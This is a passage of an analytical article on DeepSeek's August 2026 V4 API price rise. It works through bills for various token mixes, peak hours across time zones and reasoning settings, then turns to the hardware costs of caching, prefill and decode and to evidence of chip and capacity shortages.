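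A lower cache hit rate makes the bill larger but the percentage increase smaller. If only 80 per cent of the input in JPMorgan's mix were cached, Pro would cost $6.95 at peak instead of $5.68. The old bill would also have been higher, at $1.77, so the customer would pay 3.9 times as much as before. The percentage increase is smaller because uncached input, which rose the least of the three prices, would have made up more of the old bill.

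### A long-running agent

Agents read much more of their input from the cache than JPMorgan assumed in its mix. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T*, a hardware benchmark that replays real coding sessions, most of each request comes from the cache. *How DeepSeek V4 Price Cuts Rewrite the Cost Model for AI Agents* (2026) reports a cache hit rate of 98.7 per cent on V4-Pro for a user who had Pro and Flash turn a collection of prompts into a searchable local site.

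Suppose an agent uses 98 million cached input tokens, 2 million uncached input tokens and 1 million output tokens over a long job:

| | Flash old | Flash off-peak | Flash peak | Pro old | Pro off-peak | Pro peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 million cached | $0.27 | $0.69 | $1.37 | $0.36 | $2.16 | $4.31 |
| 2 million uncached | $0.28 | $0.44 | $0.88 | $0.87 | $1.32 | $2.64 |
| 1 million output | $0.28 | $0.66 | $1.32 | $0.87 | $1.98 | $3.96 |
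| Total | $0.83 | $1.79 | $3.57 | $2.10 | $5.46 | $10.91 |
| Multiple of old total | | 2.1 | 4.3 | | 2.6 | 5.2 |

The increase is almost the same as in JPMorgan's mix on Flash but clearly larger on Pro. Cached input made up 17 per cent of the agent's old bill on Pro, and its peak price is 12.1 times the old price. Uncached input and output each made up about 41.5 per cent, and their peak prices are 3.0 and 4.6 times the old ones. Averaging these multiples, weighted by each token type's share of the old bill, gives a peak bill 5.2 times the old one. At off-peak rates, cached input alone accounts for more than half of the extra $3.36.

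A small drop in the cache hit rate makes an agent much more expensive to run. At a hit rate of 95 per cent instead of 98, the same job on Pro would cost $7.37 off-peak, which is $1.91 more. At the old prices, the same drop added $1.29.

The agent job seems closer to heavy use than JPMorgan's mix does. Artificial Analysis ran its autumn test suite, which consists largely of agent tasks, on the finished V4-Pro. The model took in 13 billion tokens and generated 119 million, or about 109 input tokens for each output token. At peak rates, the output would cost $471 and the input at least $572, even if every input token were cached. At the old prices, the output would have cost $104 and the input as little as $47. For agents on Pro, rereading input used to be a minor cost but can now cost more than generating output.

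The sums can still be small. The search site cost its user a little over 0.8 yuan. Even if peak rates made it six times as expensive, it would cost about 5 yuan, or roughly 70 cents.

### Requests with nothing to reuse

Some programs, such as translation tools, send new text with each request and get back a reply of about the same length. With no cached input, a million input tokens and a million output tokens on Flash used to cost $0.14 + $0.28 = $0.42. They now cost $0.22 + $0.66 = $0.88 off-peak and $1.76 at peak, which is 2.1 and 4.2 times as much. On Pro, the same usage used to cost $0.435 + $0.87, or about $1.31, and now costs $0.66 + $1.98 = $2.64 off-peak and $5.28 at peak, which is 2.0 and 4.0 times as much.

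In yuan, the increase for such requests is exactly twofold off-peak and fourfold at peak on both models.

In all three cases, the new Flash bill is about 2.1 times the old one off-peak and 4.2 or 4.3 times at peak, so a customer can estimate it without knowing much about the token mix. The new Pro bill at peak is 4.0 to 5.2 times the old one, and a customer needs to know how much of the old bill was for cached input to estimate it.

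Customers who moved from Pro to Flash could pay less than before at off-peak hours. JPMorgan's mix costs $0.94 on Flash at off-peak rates, compared with $1.34 on Pro before the increase, and the agent job costs $1.79, compared with $2.10. At peak hours, both cost more on Flash than they used to on Pro. The finished Flash outscored the Pro preview on DeepSeek's own tests, so some of these customers would get a better model for less money, as long as it needed no more tokens for the same work.

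### Spreading the work over a week

Most customers use the models at both peak and off-peak hours. Because the peak rate is exactly double the off-peak rate, each 1% of tokens used at peak adds 1% to what the bill would be if all usage were off-peak. A customer who uses a quarter of each kind of token at peak hours therefore pays 25% more than the off-peak bill.

DeepSeek's first schedule had 49 peak hours a week, or 29 per cent of all hours. For a program running JPMorgan's mix on Pro evenly around the clock, the average bill was $3.67, or 2.7 times the old $1.34. On 23 August DeepSeek removed the weekend peaks, which cut peak hours to 35 a week, or 21 per cent, and the average bill to $3.43, or 2.6 times the old one. The multiples for Flash are the same to one decimal place.

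The agent job on Pro would cost 3.1 times the old price if it ran evenly through the week under the later schedule. Requests with no cached input would cost 2.4 times the old price on Pro and 2.5 times on Flash.

These averages are accurate for a service with users all over the world or a program that runs around the clock. They are too low for a company whose staff all work Chinese office hours, and too high for one that can wait until night in Beijing to run its work.

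### The same working day in three places

Suppose that three teams, in California, London and Beijing, each work from 9:00 to 18:00 local time on weekdays. Each uses ten times the amounts in JPMorgan's mix every day, spread evenly over the nine hours. Before 17 August each team paid $13.38 a day for Pro or $4.45 for Flash, wherever it was. With the clocks on summer time in California and London, the new daily bills are:

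| | Peak hours in local time | Working hours at peak | Pro | Flash | Multiple of old bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 18:00–21:00 and 23:00–03:00 | 0 of 9 | $28.38 | $9.43 | 2.1 |
| London | 02:00–05:00 and 07:00–11:00 | 2 of 9 | $34.69 | $11.53 | 2.6 |
| Beijing | 09:00–12:00 and 14:00–18:00 | 7 of 9 | $50.45 | $16.76 | 3.8 |

The Beijing team pays 78 per cent more than the Californian team for the same tokens. Its only cheap working hours are from noon to 14:00, when many people are at lunch. If the team does all its work in the other seven hours, its Pro bill rises to $56.76, exactly double the Californian bill.

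The Californian team finishes just as the first peak period begins, so working late is expensive on every day but Friday.

China does not change its clocks, so if the schedule stays the same, peak hours come an hour earlier in London and California during winter. A user in London then has only one working hour at peak and pays $31.53 a day for Pro. A user in California also pays $31.53 from Monday to Thursday, because their last working hour falls at peak. On Friday they still pay $28.38, because that hour falls on Saturday in Beijing.

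Location affects the cost of unattended agents less, because a Beijing company can run them after 18:00 and pay the same rates as the Californian team, provided nobody needs the results sooner.

### Reasoning effort and the cost of a task

The calculations so far assume a fixed number of tokens, but the developer can change that number, mainly through the reasoning setting. Both models reason by default, as the software company eesel AI notes in *DeepSeek V4 Flash pricing*. A higher setting lets the model reason for longer, and the developer pays the output rate for every extra token.

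Suppose a program sends Pro 1,000 requests, each with 2,000 uncached input tokens, and each answer is 500 tokens long. If the model reasons for 10,000 tokens before each answer, the batch cost about $10 at the old prices and costs $44.22 at peak now. If a lower setting cuts the reasoning to 2,000 tokens, the batch costs $12.54 at peak and $6.27 off-peak. That reduction in reasoning would make up for most of the increase at peak hours and more than all of it off-peak, if the answers were still good enough. (These token counts are only examples. The real number varies with the question.)

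The default reasoning setting is high. Until the August update, DeepSeek ran Pro at high even when a developer requested low, so only Flash could run at low. Pro also ran at max when a developer requested "xhigh", a level that some other companies' tools use. According to a later version of DeepSeek's guide, both models run at low when a developer requests it, and a request for "xhigh" runs as high. Some programs may therefore have started using less reasoning without any change by their developers.

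In its autumn tests, Artificial Analysis measured the finished Pro at several settings, all at the same token prices:

| Setting | Score on the index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 23 | $1.77 |
| High | 21 | $0.85 |
| No reasoning | 13 | $0.98 |

The max reasoning setting cost about twice as much as high and scored two points more. Turning reasoning off saved no money compared with high, and the model did much worse. Without planning, the model probably takes more steps and makes more failed attempts, rereading its history each time.

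Longer answers probably explain only a small part of the difference in cost between max and high. Artificial Analysis's times and speeds imply roughly 100,000 output tokens per task at max and 70,000 at high. At peak rates, the extra 30,000 tokens cost about 12 cents, but the gap is 92 cents. Most of the rest must be input. An agent's earlier reasoning goes back to the model with every later request, so the developer pays for it once as output and then repeatedly as input. On Pro, reading a reasoning token from the cache 90 times now costs as much as generating it once, compared with 240 times before the increase.

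New model versions also change the number of tokens a task takes. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that V4-Flash-0731 needed about 206 million output tokens for the summer version of the index, 12 per cent fewer than the April preview's 234 million. The preview's output cost $65.52 at the old price, and V4-Flash-0731's would cost $271.92 at the peak price. Because the new version uses fewer tokens, that total is 4.2 times as high, while the price per token is 4.7 times as high.

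The choice of tasks can affect the cost more than any of this. Tabbit's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max Effort) Intelligence Index, Cost, and Positioning* (2026) preserves figures that Artificial Analysis published for Pro in August. The full run cost $604.51, or $0.25 a task, and produced 130 million output tokens. If Artificial Analysis applied the peak rates it listed, output made up about 85 per cent of that cost, and the run cost between 4.2 and 5.0 times what it would have at the old prices, depending on how much of the input was cached. By autumn, the same model at the same setting and token prices cost $1.77 a task, seven times as much as in August, because the tasks in the index had changed.

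## What computing each charge pays for

DeepSeek charges separately for three jobs its servers do for each request: loading stored text, reading new text and writing a reply. Each job strains a different part of the hardware.

Suppose a coding agent is partway through a job on V4-Pro. Its next request repeats a history of 100,000 tokens and adds 500 tokens that a tool has just returned. The model replies with 400 tokens. These proportions are realistic, judging by the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis collected for its benchmark. The vLLM project (2026), which develops open-source software for running models, reports that those sessions had a median of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, with more than 96 per cent of the input coming from the cache.

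A thousand such requests would cost:

| Job | Charge | Main constraint | Before 17 August | New peak rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading the history | Cached input | Storage and data transfer | $0.36 | $4.40 |
| Reading the new text | Uncached input | Arithmetic | $0.22 | $0.66 |
| Writing the reply | Output | Memory size and speed | $0.35 | $1.58 |
| Total | | | $0.93 | $6.64 |

Loading takes very little computation, but it now makes up two-thirds of this bill.

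### Loading, reading and writing

In each of its layers, a language model computes two sets of numbers for every token, a key and a value. In a step called attention, the model compares each later token with the earlier keys to see which are relevant, then uses their values. A token's keys and values depend only on the text up to that point, so DeepSeek can store them in a KV cache and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. A change near the start would alter the keys and values of everything after it, which is why the cached price applies only to text that matches from the first token.

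In a separate post about V4, vLLM puts the KV cache for a million tokens at 9.62 GiB, or about half that at the lower precision its software uses in practice. The agent's history would therefore be roughly half a gigabyte. According to *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at DeepSeek and two Beijing universities on loading caches faster, eight processors in a standard Nvidia installation share a storage link of up to 400 gigabits a second. At that speed, the history would load in about a hundredth of a second.

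Processing a prompt again would take far longer than reading it from the cache. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports that two servers, each with eight Nvidia H20 chips, needed about 8 seconds to read a prompt of 128,000 tokens. The H20 is common in China and has limited arithmetic power. When DeepSeek introduced the cached price in 2024, it reported that the cache cut the wait for the first token of a reply to a 128,000-token prompt from 13 seconds to half a second.

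The model then processes the 500 new tokens, a stage called prefill. It already has all of this text, so it can process the tokens together. Each weight a chip fetches from memory is used for many tokens, and the chip spends most of its time on arithmetic. Excluding attention, each token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, or about 100 billion on Pro and 26 billion on Flash.

Writing the reply, or decode, is slower because the model needs each token before it can work out the next. Without shortcuts, the chips go through the whole model 400 times for a 400-token reply. Each time, they fetch weights and parts of the KV cache from memory and do a small amount of arithmetic.

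LMSYS compared Nvidia's H20 with the newer B300, which has about 45.6 times the peak arithmetic speed but only 1.67 times the memory bandwidth. The B300 generated a single V4-Pro reply only 1.42 times as fast. LMSYS credits its own software for the small gap, but a small gap would also be expected if the chips spend most of their time waiting for data from memory.

DeepSeek can make decode cheaper by generating many customers' replies at once, so that the replies share the work of fetching the weights. In LMSYS's tests with short prompts, an H20 generated 77 tokens a second for one request and 760 in total for 32 requests. Speculative decoding also helps, because the large model checks several guessed tokens in one pass. It raised the speed of a single reply from about 38 tokens a second to between 148 and 174. Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding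 to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* that checking too many guesses makes arithmetic the constraint again.

These measurements also give a rough idea of how much more an output token should cost than an uncached input token. LMSYS's headline speeds for one server are 8,450 input tokens and 4,670 output tokens a second, so an output token takes about 1.8 times as much server time. DeepSeek's own figures from February 2025, for its older V3 and R1 models, give a similar ratio. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's figures of 73,700 input tokens a second for each server, including cached ones, and 14,800 output tokens. Since 56.3 per cent of the input came from the cache, each server processed about 32,000 uncached input tokens a second, 2.2 times the output rate.

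Both ratios are close to the two-to-one price ratio DeepSeek used until August. The new three-to-one ratio fits them less well, but long histories could justify it. With a million tokens of context, LMSYS's servers read nearly five times as many tokens a second as they wrote.

### How V4 shortens the work

In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so both the arithmetic and the KV cache grow with the length of the text. V4 reduces both by merging the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, using two methods in alternating layers. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the methods in detail.

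The first is compressed sparse attention, which merges the entries of every four tokens into one. A million-token text then has about 250,000 entries in each of these layers. For each new token, Pro reads only the 1,024 entries that seem most relevant, and Flash reads 512. A small component called the lightning indexer chooses them. It still has to score all 250,000 entries, but each comparison takes little compute because it uses shorter keys at low precision.

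Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry, so a million tokens become about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to read them all. The layers that use it give the model a coarse view of the whole text, while the other layers give it a more detailed view of selected passages.

Merging loses detail, and recent words usually matter most for choosing the next one, so the model also keeps a sliding window of unmerged entries for the last 128 tokens. Every layer needs this window because a new token cannot yet use the merged entry for its own group.

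DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, Pro needs 27 per cent of the arithmetic per token and 10 per cent of the KV cache that the previous model, V3.2, needs. For Flash, it estimates 10 per cent of the arithmetic and 7 per cent of the cache. vLLM calculates a similar saving for Pro's cache, which takes 9.62 GiB, compared with 83.9 GiB for a model built like V3.2.

These savings are largest for very long texts. On a short question, attention is a small part of the computation, and Pro probably needs more arithmetic than V3.2 did because it has 49 billion active parameters, compared with V3.2's 37 billion. The design therefore helps most with agents and long documents.

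### Where the caches sit and why agents fill them

While the model writes a reply, its KV cache and weights must both be in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with the processor. On a server with eight of the larger H20s, LMSYS had room for only one request with a million tokens of context.

Long prompts reduce a chip's total output more by limiting how many requests it has room for than by slowing each one down. In LMSYS's largest setup, a chip handling one request generated 75 tokens a second after a 4,000-token prompt and 67 after a million-token one, because V4's attention had removed most of the slowdown from length. But the chip could handle 32 of the short requests at once and only four of the long ones, so its total output fell from 703 tokens a second to 177. DeepSeek charges the same price for an output token in both cases, so customers with short prompts probably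 subsidize those with long ones.

Agents have made long histories much more common. In DeepSeek's figures from February 2025, the model had an average of 4,989 tokens of context when it wrote each token. The median input in SemiAnalysis's coding sessions is 28 times as long. Coding agents are only part of DeepSeek's traffic, but for those customers the growth in context has outweighed a tenfold reduction in cache size. In 44 per cent of the coding sessions, agents also started other agents, which build up histories of their own.

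Between requests, DeepSeek moves the cache from HBM to solid-state disks (SSDs). The servers' ordinary memory is faster, but Wu and colleagues write that it would hold only a small proportion of agents' histories and would cost more. In the coding tasks they recorded, an agent made an average of 157 requests. The average history was 32,700 tokens, and each request added only 429 more.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on a later model, describes how the company stored V4's caches. DeepSeek provided enough SSD space to keep entries for more than 72 hours under typical use. Nearly half of that space went to sliding-window entries, even though the window covers only 128 tokens.

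The window takes up so much space because its entries are uncompressed and exist in every layer. For the same number of tokens, they are about eight times as large as the merged entries, so one saved window needs as much space as the merged entries of about 1,000 tokens. DeepSeek saved two windows for each request, one at the end of the prompt and one at the end of the reply. In the example above, the agent adds 900 tokens to its history, and the two windows take up as much space as the merged entries of about 2,000 more.

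DeepSeek could have left the windows out and recomputed them when needed. To do this exactly, Pro, which has 61 layers, would have to process 61 × 128 = 7,808 tokens again, more than 15 times the 500 new tokens in the agent's request. DeepSeek found this much computation impractical.

In the caching guide's example, the second question about a financial report gets no discount, even though DeepSeek has already stored the report's merged entries. DeepSeek saved no window at the point where the two requests diverge, so the model cannot resume from there. DeepSeek attributes the rule to the sliding window.

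Other companies also had trouble with the window. *Serving DeepSeek-V4*, from the American host Together AI, describes an early version of the company's software that kept window entries for the whole text. That version needed about 3.8 kilobytes per token, compared with 3.4 for the company's version of V3, so V4's compression saved no memory.

Moving the caches also limits processing. Wu and colleagues found that processors sat idle during agent work because the storage links to the prefill servers were full, while the links to the decode servers were mostly unused. Their system sends some of the cache through the decode servers, which nearly doubled the number of tokens processed in some tests. They expect newer chips to make the problem worse because arithmetic speed has grown much faster than link speed. The ratio of link speed to arithmetic speed fell by a factor of 14.4 between Nvidia's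 Ampere and Blackwell generations.

More efficient attention does not necessarily reduce the time spent waiting for data. V3.2 needed less arithmetic than V3 for the same text but had to load about as much cache, so waiting took up a larger share of its running time. V4 reduces both the arithmetic and the cache, which should shorten the wait.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* opens by explaining that agents have made DeepSeek's work increasingly input-heavy. Prefill was still expensive, and large caches still strained HBM, SSDs and the connections between them. DeepSeek called these demands together "the primary bottleneck to further lowering deployment costs" and designed V4.1-Flash to need about an eighth as much stored cache as V4-Flash.

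### How well the new rates match these costs

Cached input can be so cheap because loading it avoids nearly all of the arithmetic of prefill, and because DeepSeek's models have caches small enough to keep on disks. But it is hard to justify the new cached price by hardware costs alone.

vLLM ran agent sessions on V4-Pro with 12 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, at an estimated total cost of $27.72 an hour. Each processor handled 83,000 tokens a second, counting cached input, uncached input and output together. This works out at about $0.008 per million tokens. A cached token should cost less than that average, because the average includes the tokens that need prefill and decode. Pro's new off-peak price of $0.022 is nearly three times the average, and the peak price is nearly six times. The old price of $0.0036 was less than half of it and could have been above or below cost.

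DeepSeek's own costs may well be higher. It may have less efficient chips, its servers are not always full, and vLLM's figure may not cover three days of storage on SSDs. But they would have to be several times higher to account for the new price.

DeepSeek has not said why it raised Pro's cached price twelvefold. In its August notice, the company said only that cheaper off-peak rates would allow more flexible scheduling. A shortage of storage and data transfer capacity is a plausible reason, but this is an inference from what DeepSeek later wrote about V4's caches in an engineering report that does not discuss the price increase.

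DeepSeek's cache pricing is also poorly suited to a shortage of disk space, because customers pay each time they reuse stored text, however long DeepSeek has kept it. An agent that rereads its history fifty times pays fifty times for text stored once. A customer who sends a long document and never returns pays nothing extra for storage. OpenAI, by contrast, charges for writing to the cache, at 1.25 times the uncached rate to keep text for at least 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours. DeepSeek's charge makes more sense as a price for moving the cache and for the HBM it occupies during a reply, since both costs recur with every request.

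A shortage of either kind would also have affected Flash, whose cached price rose only fivefold. Pro's cached price rose more because DeepSeek now sets it at three times Flash's, up from 1.25 times. DeepSeek's efficiency figures imply that Pro's cache is about 1.4 times as large as Flash's, so the old price ratio matched the difference in storage and data transfer more closely than the new one does.

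For uncached input, a ratio of three is easier to explain, since Pro has 3.8 times as many active parameters as Flash. A higher price for Pro's cached input might also be justified if HBM is scarcer on Pro's servers because the model's weights take up much more room. It seems more likely that DeepSeek wanted one simple rule for the whole price list and applied the threefold ratio to cached input as well.

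## Demand, chip supply and the higher price in Beijing working hours

DeepSeek has given only one public reason for the August prices, which Rai quotes as "to allocate resources more reasonably". In the English notice, DeepSeek added that cheaper off-peak rates would allow "more flexible workload scheduling". Charging double in office hours makes most sense if DeepSeek had too few machines at those times. DeepSeek did not mention a shortage in either statement, but there is a fair amount of evidence for one. It is less clear whether a shortage also explains why customers now pay more at three in the morning.

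### Building for the busiest hour

DeepSeek needs enough servers for the busiest hour of the day, because it cannot generate replies in advance. It pays for those servers around the clock, since most of a server's cost is the purchase price or the rent. If most customers work in Chinese offices, some of the servers have no customers to serve at night.

DeepSeek described this pattern in March 2025, saying that it ran its models on all available servers by day and moved some servers to research and training at night. Over one 24-hour period at the end of February, it used 278 servers at peak and about 227 on average. MiniMax also uses its quiet hours for experiments and data labelling, and keeps its machines busy more than 90 per cent of the time, according to Wallstreetcn. Machines may therefore still be in use at night, but they bring in no money from customers while they do other work.

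DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compares DeepSeek's peak prices to those of cloud computing and electricity. Electricity is the classic case, because it is expensive to store and a supplier needs enough power stations for the busiest hour. The usual remedy is what economists call peak-load pricing, in which customers who use the service at the busiest time pay for the capacity needed only then. Customers at other times pay little more than the running costs.

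Suppose that DeepSeek's customers keep 100 servers busy during the seven peak hours and 40 during the other 17. DeepSeek must then have 100 servers, and customers use 7 × 100 + 17 × 40 = 1,380 server-hours a day out of 2,400. DeepSeek now makes peak hours more expensive, and customers move a fifth of their peak work to other times:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Servers busy in peak hours | 100 | 80 |
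| Servers busy in other hours | 40 | about 48 |
| Servers DeepSeek must have | 100 | 80 |
| Server-hours used each day | 1,380 | 1,380 |
| Share of the fleet's time in use | 57.5% | 72% |

DeepSeek could do the same work with 80 servers instead of 100. A company that has trouble getting chips would more likely keep all 100 and do 25 per cent more work, which would otherwise have required 125 servers.

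The table assumes that the postponed jobs spread evenly over the off-peak hours. If customers set them all to run between 18:00 and 19:00, when the price has just halved, DeepSeek would need 180 servers for that hour and would be worse off than before. Limits on how many requests each customer can run at once help prevent this.

### Jobs that can wait

A company that wants to translate an archive, label a million documents or generate test data can usually run the job at 22:00 instead of 10:00. Some agents can also wait, such as one that checks a day's code changes before the next morning, but a customer-service chatbot or a coding assistant has to answer when somebody asks.

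APIYI (2026), which resells access to DeepSeek's models, points out that the two peak periods match the two halves of a Chinese working day, and that customers can realistically move only offline batch work out of them. APIYI is surely right about the hours, but it had an interest in blaming a shortage because it was explaining its own higher prices to customers.

A company with a live product can pay double, use a smaller model or buy from another host. Peak pricing therefore helps DeepSeek even if hardly anyone reschedules a job, because DeepSeek earns more from the customers who stay and has more capacity at the busiest time if others leave. It also makes DeepSeek relatively more attractive to offices in the Americas, which work while most of China sleeps and use servers that would otherwise be less busy.

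### The night discount of 2025

DeepSeek had previously tried to shift API use to the night. After its app's success in January 2025, demand for the API exceeded the company's capacity. On 25 February it let customers add money to their API accounts again but warned that capacity would be limited during the day. The next day it began its eight-hour night discount, as BNN Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Slashes Off-Peak Prices to Balance Out AI Demand* (2025) reports. DeepSeek said it wanted to encourage customers to make full use of the quiet hours, according to TMTPost (2025).

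The 2025 discount and the two schemes of 2026 all give customers a reason to move their work, but they treat a customer who does so very differently:

| | February 2025 | June 2026 plan | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive hours per day | 16 | 7 | 7 |
| Price in those hours | Unchanged | Doubled | 3 to 12 times the old price |
| Price in the other hours | 50% lower for V3, 75% lower for R1 | Unchanged | 1.5 to 6 times the old price |

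Running an R1 job at night in 2025 cut its cost by three quarters. After the August 2026 price increase, a V4 job run at night cost half as much as during the day, but still more than it had at any hour the week before.

Customers move jobs because of the difference between peak and off-peak prices. The 2025 discount created that difference without charging anyone more, and it gave R1 customers a stronger incentive than there is now. If DeepSeek had only wanted to spread the work more evenly in August, it could have used another discount or the surcharge it had announced in June.

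### How fast demand was growing

V4 Flash handled the most tokens of any model on the reseller OpenRouter in the week from 27 July to 2 August, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 Flash tops OpenRouter weekly ranking with 7.22 trillion tokens* (2026). 凤凰网's *中国AI大模型调用量连续十五周领跑* (2026) reports that the finished version, V4-Flash-0731, took first place the following week with 8.83 trillion tokens, up 570 per cent. The April preview fell by 19 per cent to 5.88 trillion.

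The 570 per cent increase is less dramatic than it looks because DeepSeek released the new version on the evening of 31 July, so the earlier week included only about two and a half days of its traffic. Its tokens per day rose to roughly two and a half times their earlier level. The two versions together grew from about 8.5 trillion tokens to 14.7 trillion, an increase of 72 per cent in a week, which is still large for a model that was already in first place. They accounted for about half of OpenRouter's growth that week, when its total reached a record 69.0 trillion, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek暴涨570%登顶，MiniMax等八款国产模型排名齐跌*. Some customers may also have hurried to finish jobs at the old price, since DeepSeek's warning came on the Thursday of that week.

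Much of this traffic did not reach DeepSeek's servers. OpenRouter also sends requests to third-party hosts, and DeepSeek had already replaced the preview with the new version on its own API, so other companies probably handled most of the preview's 5.88 trillion tokens, which were 40 per cent of the combined total.

Other platforms saw a similar jump. The team behind OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, counted 8 trillion V4-Flash tokens on 1 August alone, nearly as many as OpenRouter processed for both versions in the whole week. According to 华尔街见闻's *超7万亿！DeepSeek V4 Flash单周调用量登顶全球第一*, 5 trillion of them came from free trials and 3 trillion from paid use. The paid figure is the better guide to what developers would pay for, because people use far more of a model when it is free.

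Ollama, a platform best known for running models on people's own computers, said V4-Flash-0731 was gaining use faster than any model it had measured. TechCentral.ie's *DeepSeek announces steep price increase due to rising demand* (2026) reports that Ollama was adding capacity in the United States and Europe. The headline attributes the price increase to rising demand, but DeepSeek had not said so.

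These counts show that developers everywhere wanted the new Flash. They are a weaker measure of how busy DeepSeek was, because most of its traffic does not go through these platforms. By early November a single product, DeepSeek Harness, was using 92 trillion tokens a day, according to a headline in Yicai. That is more in one day than all the models on OpenRouter processed in the record week of August.

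### Outages and limits

DeepSeek has been more open about a shortage when explaining its outages. Xu reports that the company attributed several interruptions in 2026 to an imbalance between the supply and demand of computing power, and to systems that were not resilient enough. The last interruption before the price warning, on 22 July, lasted about four hours.

This is the closest DeepSeek has come to confirming the scarcity explanation. But it named two causes, and charging more in working hours can help with only one of them. Moving customers' work to the evening does not prevent outages caused by network failures or faulty updates.

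Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Suffers Nearly Five-Hour AI Service Outage* reports at least ten incidents on DeepSeek's status page between January and mid-October. The two longer ones it describes came after the price increase. On 15 September the website and API were partly unavailable for about three hours. On 15 October the app and API were down from 8:11 to 13:04, starting 49 minutes before the morning peak and lasting through all of it. DeepSeek said at 9:06 that it had found the root cause and was repairing it, which, with the early start, sounds more like a fault than too many requests. The article mentions no outage in August, so there is no sign that the service was failing under load when DeepSeek set the new prices.

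In January 2025 DeepSeek did not limit how much each customer could use at once, and Willison (2025) called its API the only hosted language model API he had seen without such a limit. DeepSeek promised to try to serve every request and warned only that replies might be slow when its servers were busy. By August 2026 it capped each account's simultaneous requests, at 500 for V4-Pro.

According to DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation*, a request counts towards the limit from when the customer sends it until the reply is complete, and the server rejects any request above the limit with an error. If an accepted request has not started after ten minutes, the server closes the connection. If each request takes 30 seconds, an account could run 60,000 an hour on Pro, which is enough for most developers but can be too few for a reseller with thousands of customers.

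Customers can ask for a higher limit, and DeepSeek charges nothing extra for granting one. APIYI concludes that DeepSeek rations its capacity mainly by approving or refusing these requests, and less through price. I would not put much weight on the limits alone as evidence of a shortage, because Willison's surprise in 2025 shows that nearly every provider had them, including those with plenty of machines.

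### Goldman Sachs's reading in July

The bank Goldman Sachs looked at the June surcharge plan in a research note of 3 July. It saw no sign of weakening demand in the plan. On the contrary, it wrote, demand was still rising while computing was becoming scarce, according to Wallstreetcn. It calculated that the surcharge would raise the blended price from $0.17 to $0.35 per million tokens for Pro and from $0.06 to $0.12 for Flash. (Xu describes the higher figures as averages under the new scheme, but they are about double the old prices, so they must be the peak prices.)

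Goldman's view fits the following month's traffic figures, but it is weak evidence about DeepSeek's motives. According to Wallstreetcn, the bank inferred the shortage at least partly from the surcharge, so using the note to explain the surcharge would be circular. Its article is also mostly about the strengths of MiniMax, whose shares Goldman expected to rise. In addition, the plan Goldman assessed left off-peak prices unchanged, whereas six weeks later DeepSeek raised prices at every hour. Xu writes that the market mostly took the earlier plan as a sign of more precise demand management and did not think DeepSeek was giving up its low prices.

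### Chips from Nvidia and Huawei

DeepSeek cannot freely buy more machines when demand grows, because the United States began restricting sales of the best AI chips to China in 2022. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) quotes the analyst Grace Shao, who describes Chinese AI companies as short of computing power, capital and talent. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) says that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

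The export limits have also helped Huawei sell its own chips, as Geo News (2026) notes. These are cheaper than Nvidia's, and George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Gordon that a Chinese company could buy ten local chips for the price of one from Nvidia. But Huawei struggles to make enough good ones. Shan and Patel explain that only a fraction of its Ascend 950 processors and memory stacks reach the intended specification, so Huawei sorts both into grades and combines weaker memory with weaker processors. DeepSeek also had to adapt its software to the new chips, and it did not publish Ascend versions of several of its main programming tools until 30 September.

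In April, DeepSeek forecast that Pro's price would fall later in the year as Huawei made more of these chips, which Fortune (2026) also reported. Instead, DeepSeek cut the price the day after the launch, long before new chips could have made a difference, and raised it in August. Huawei may have delivered late, or demand may have grown faster than deliveries. Either would fit the scarcity explanation, but the April cut shows that DeepSeek was also willing to set Pro's price without waiting for chips.

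Renting machines was also becoming more expensive. The Next Web reported at the beginning of July that Amazon had recently raised its prices for graphics processors because of a memory shortage. Such a shortage is a particular problem for a company whose customers run agents, because agents' long histories take up so much memory. But higher rents raise DeepSeek's costs only on the machines it rents, and the company has not said how many it rents.

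DeepSeek was also getting more work out of its chips. Days before it announced the June surcharge, it presented DSpark, a speculative decoding system that it said could make replies up to 85 per cent faster. A shortage in August would therefore have meant that demand was growing faster than these gains as well.

By December, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for V4.1-Flash, a later model, according to DeepSeek (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). In a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, and half of them got their first output token within 277 milliseconds.

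凤凰网 adds that 97.2 per cent of this input came from the cache and that a fully loaded chip could read about 26,000 uncached tokens a second. An average request therefore had about 2,800 uncached tokens, and one chip could read those for nine requests every second. Without the cache, it would need nearly four seconds for each request. DeepSeek's capacity therefore depends on how much input its customers repeat, as well as on how many chips it has.

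The December figures show that the chips DeepSeek was waiting for in April eventually arrived in useful numbers. They do not show how many it had in August, and "substantial" could mean a tenth of the traffic or most of it. DeepSeek's published code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Shan and Patel expect the company to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or possibly 2027.

### Why the night price rose too

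A shortage of computing power during working hours explains well why DeepSeek's new prices vary by time of day, but it does not explain how high they are. The peak periods follow the Chinese office day, DeepSeek soon exempted weekends, and the company had already complained of having too little computing power.

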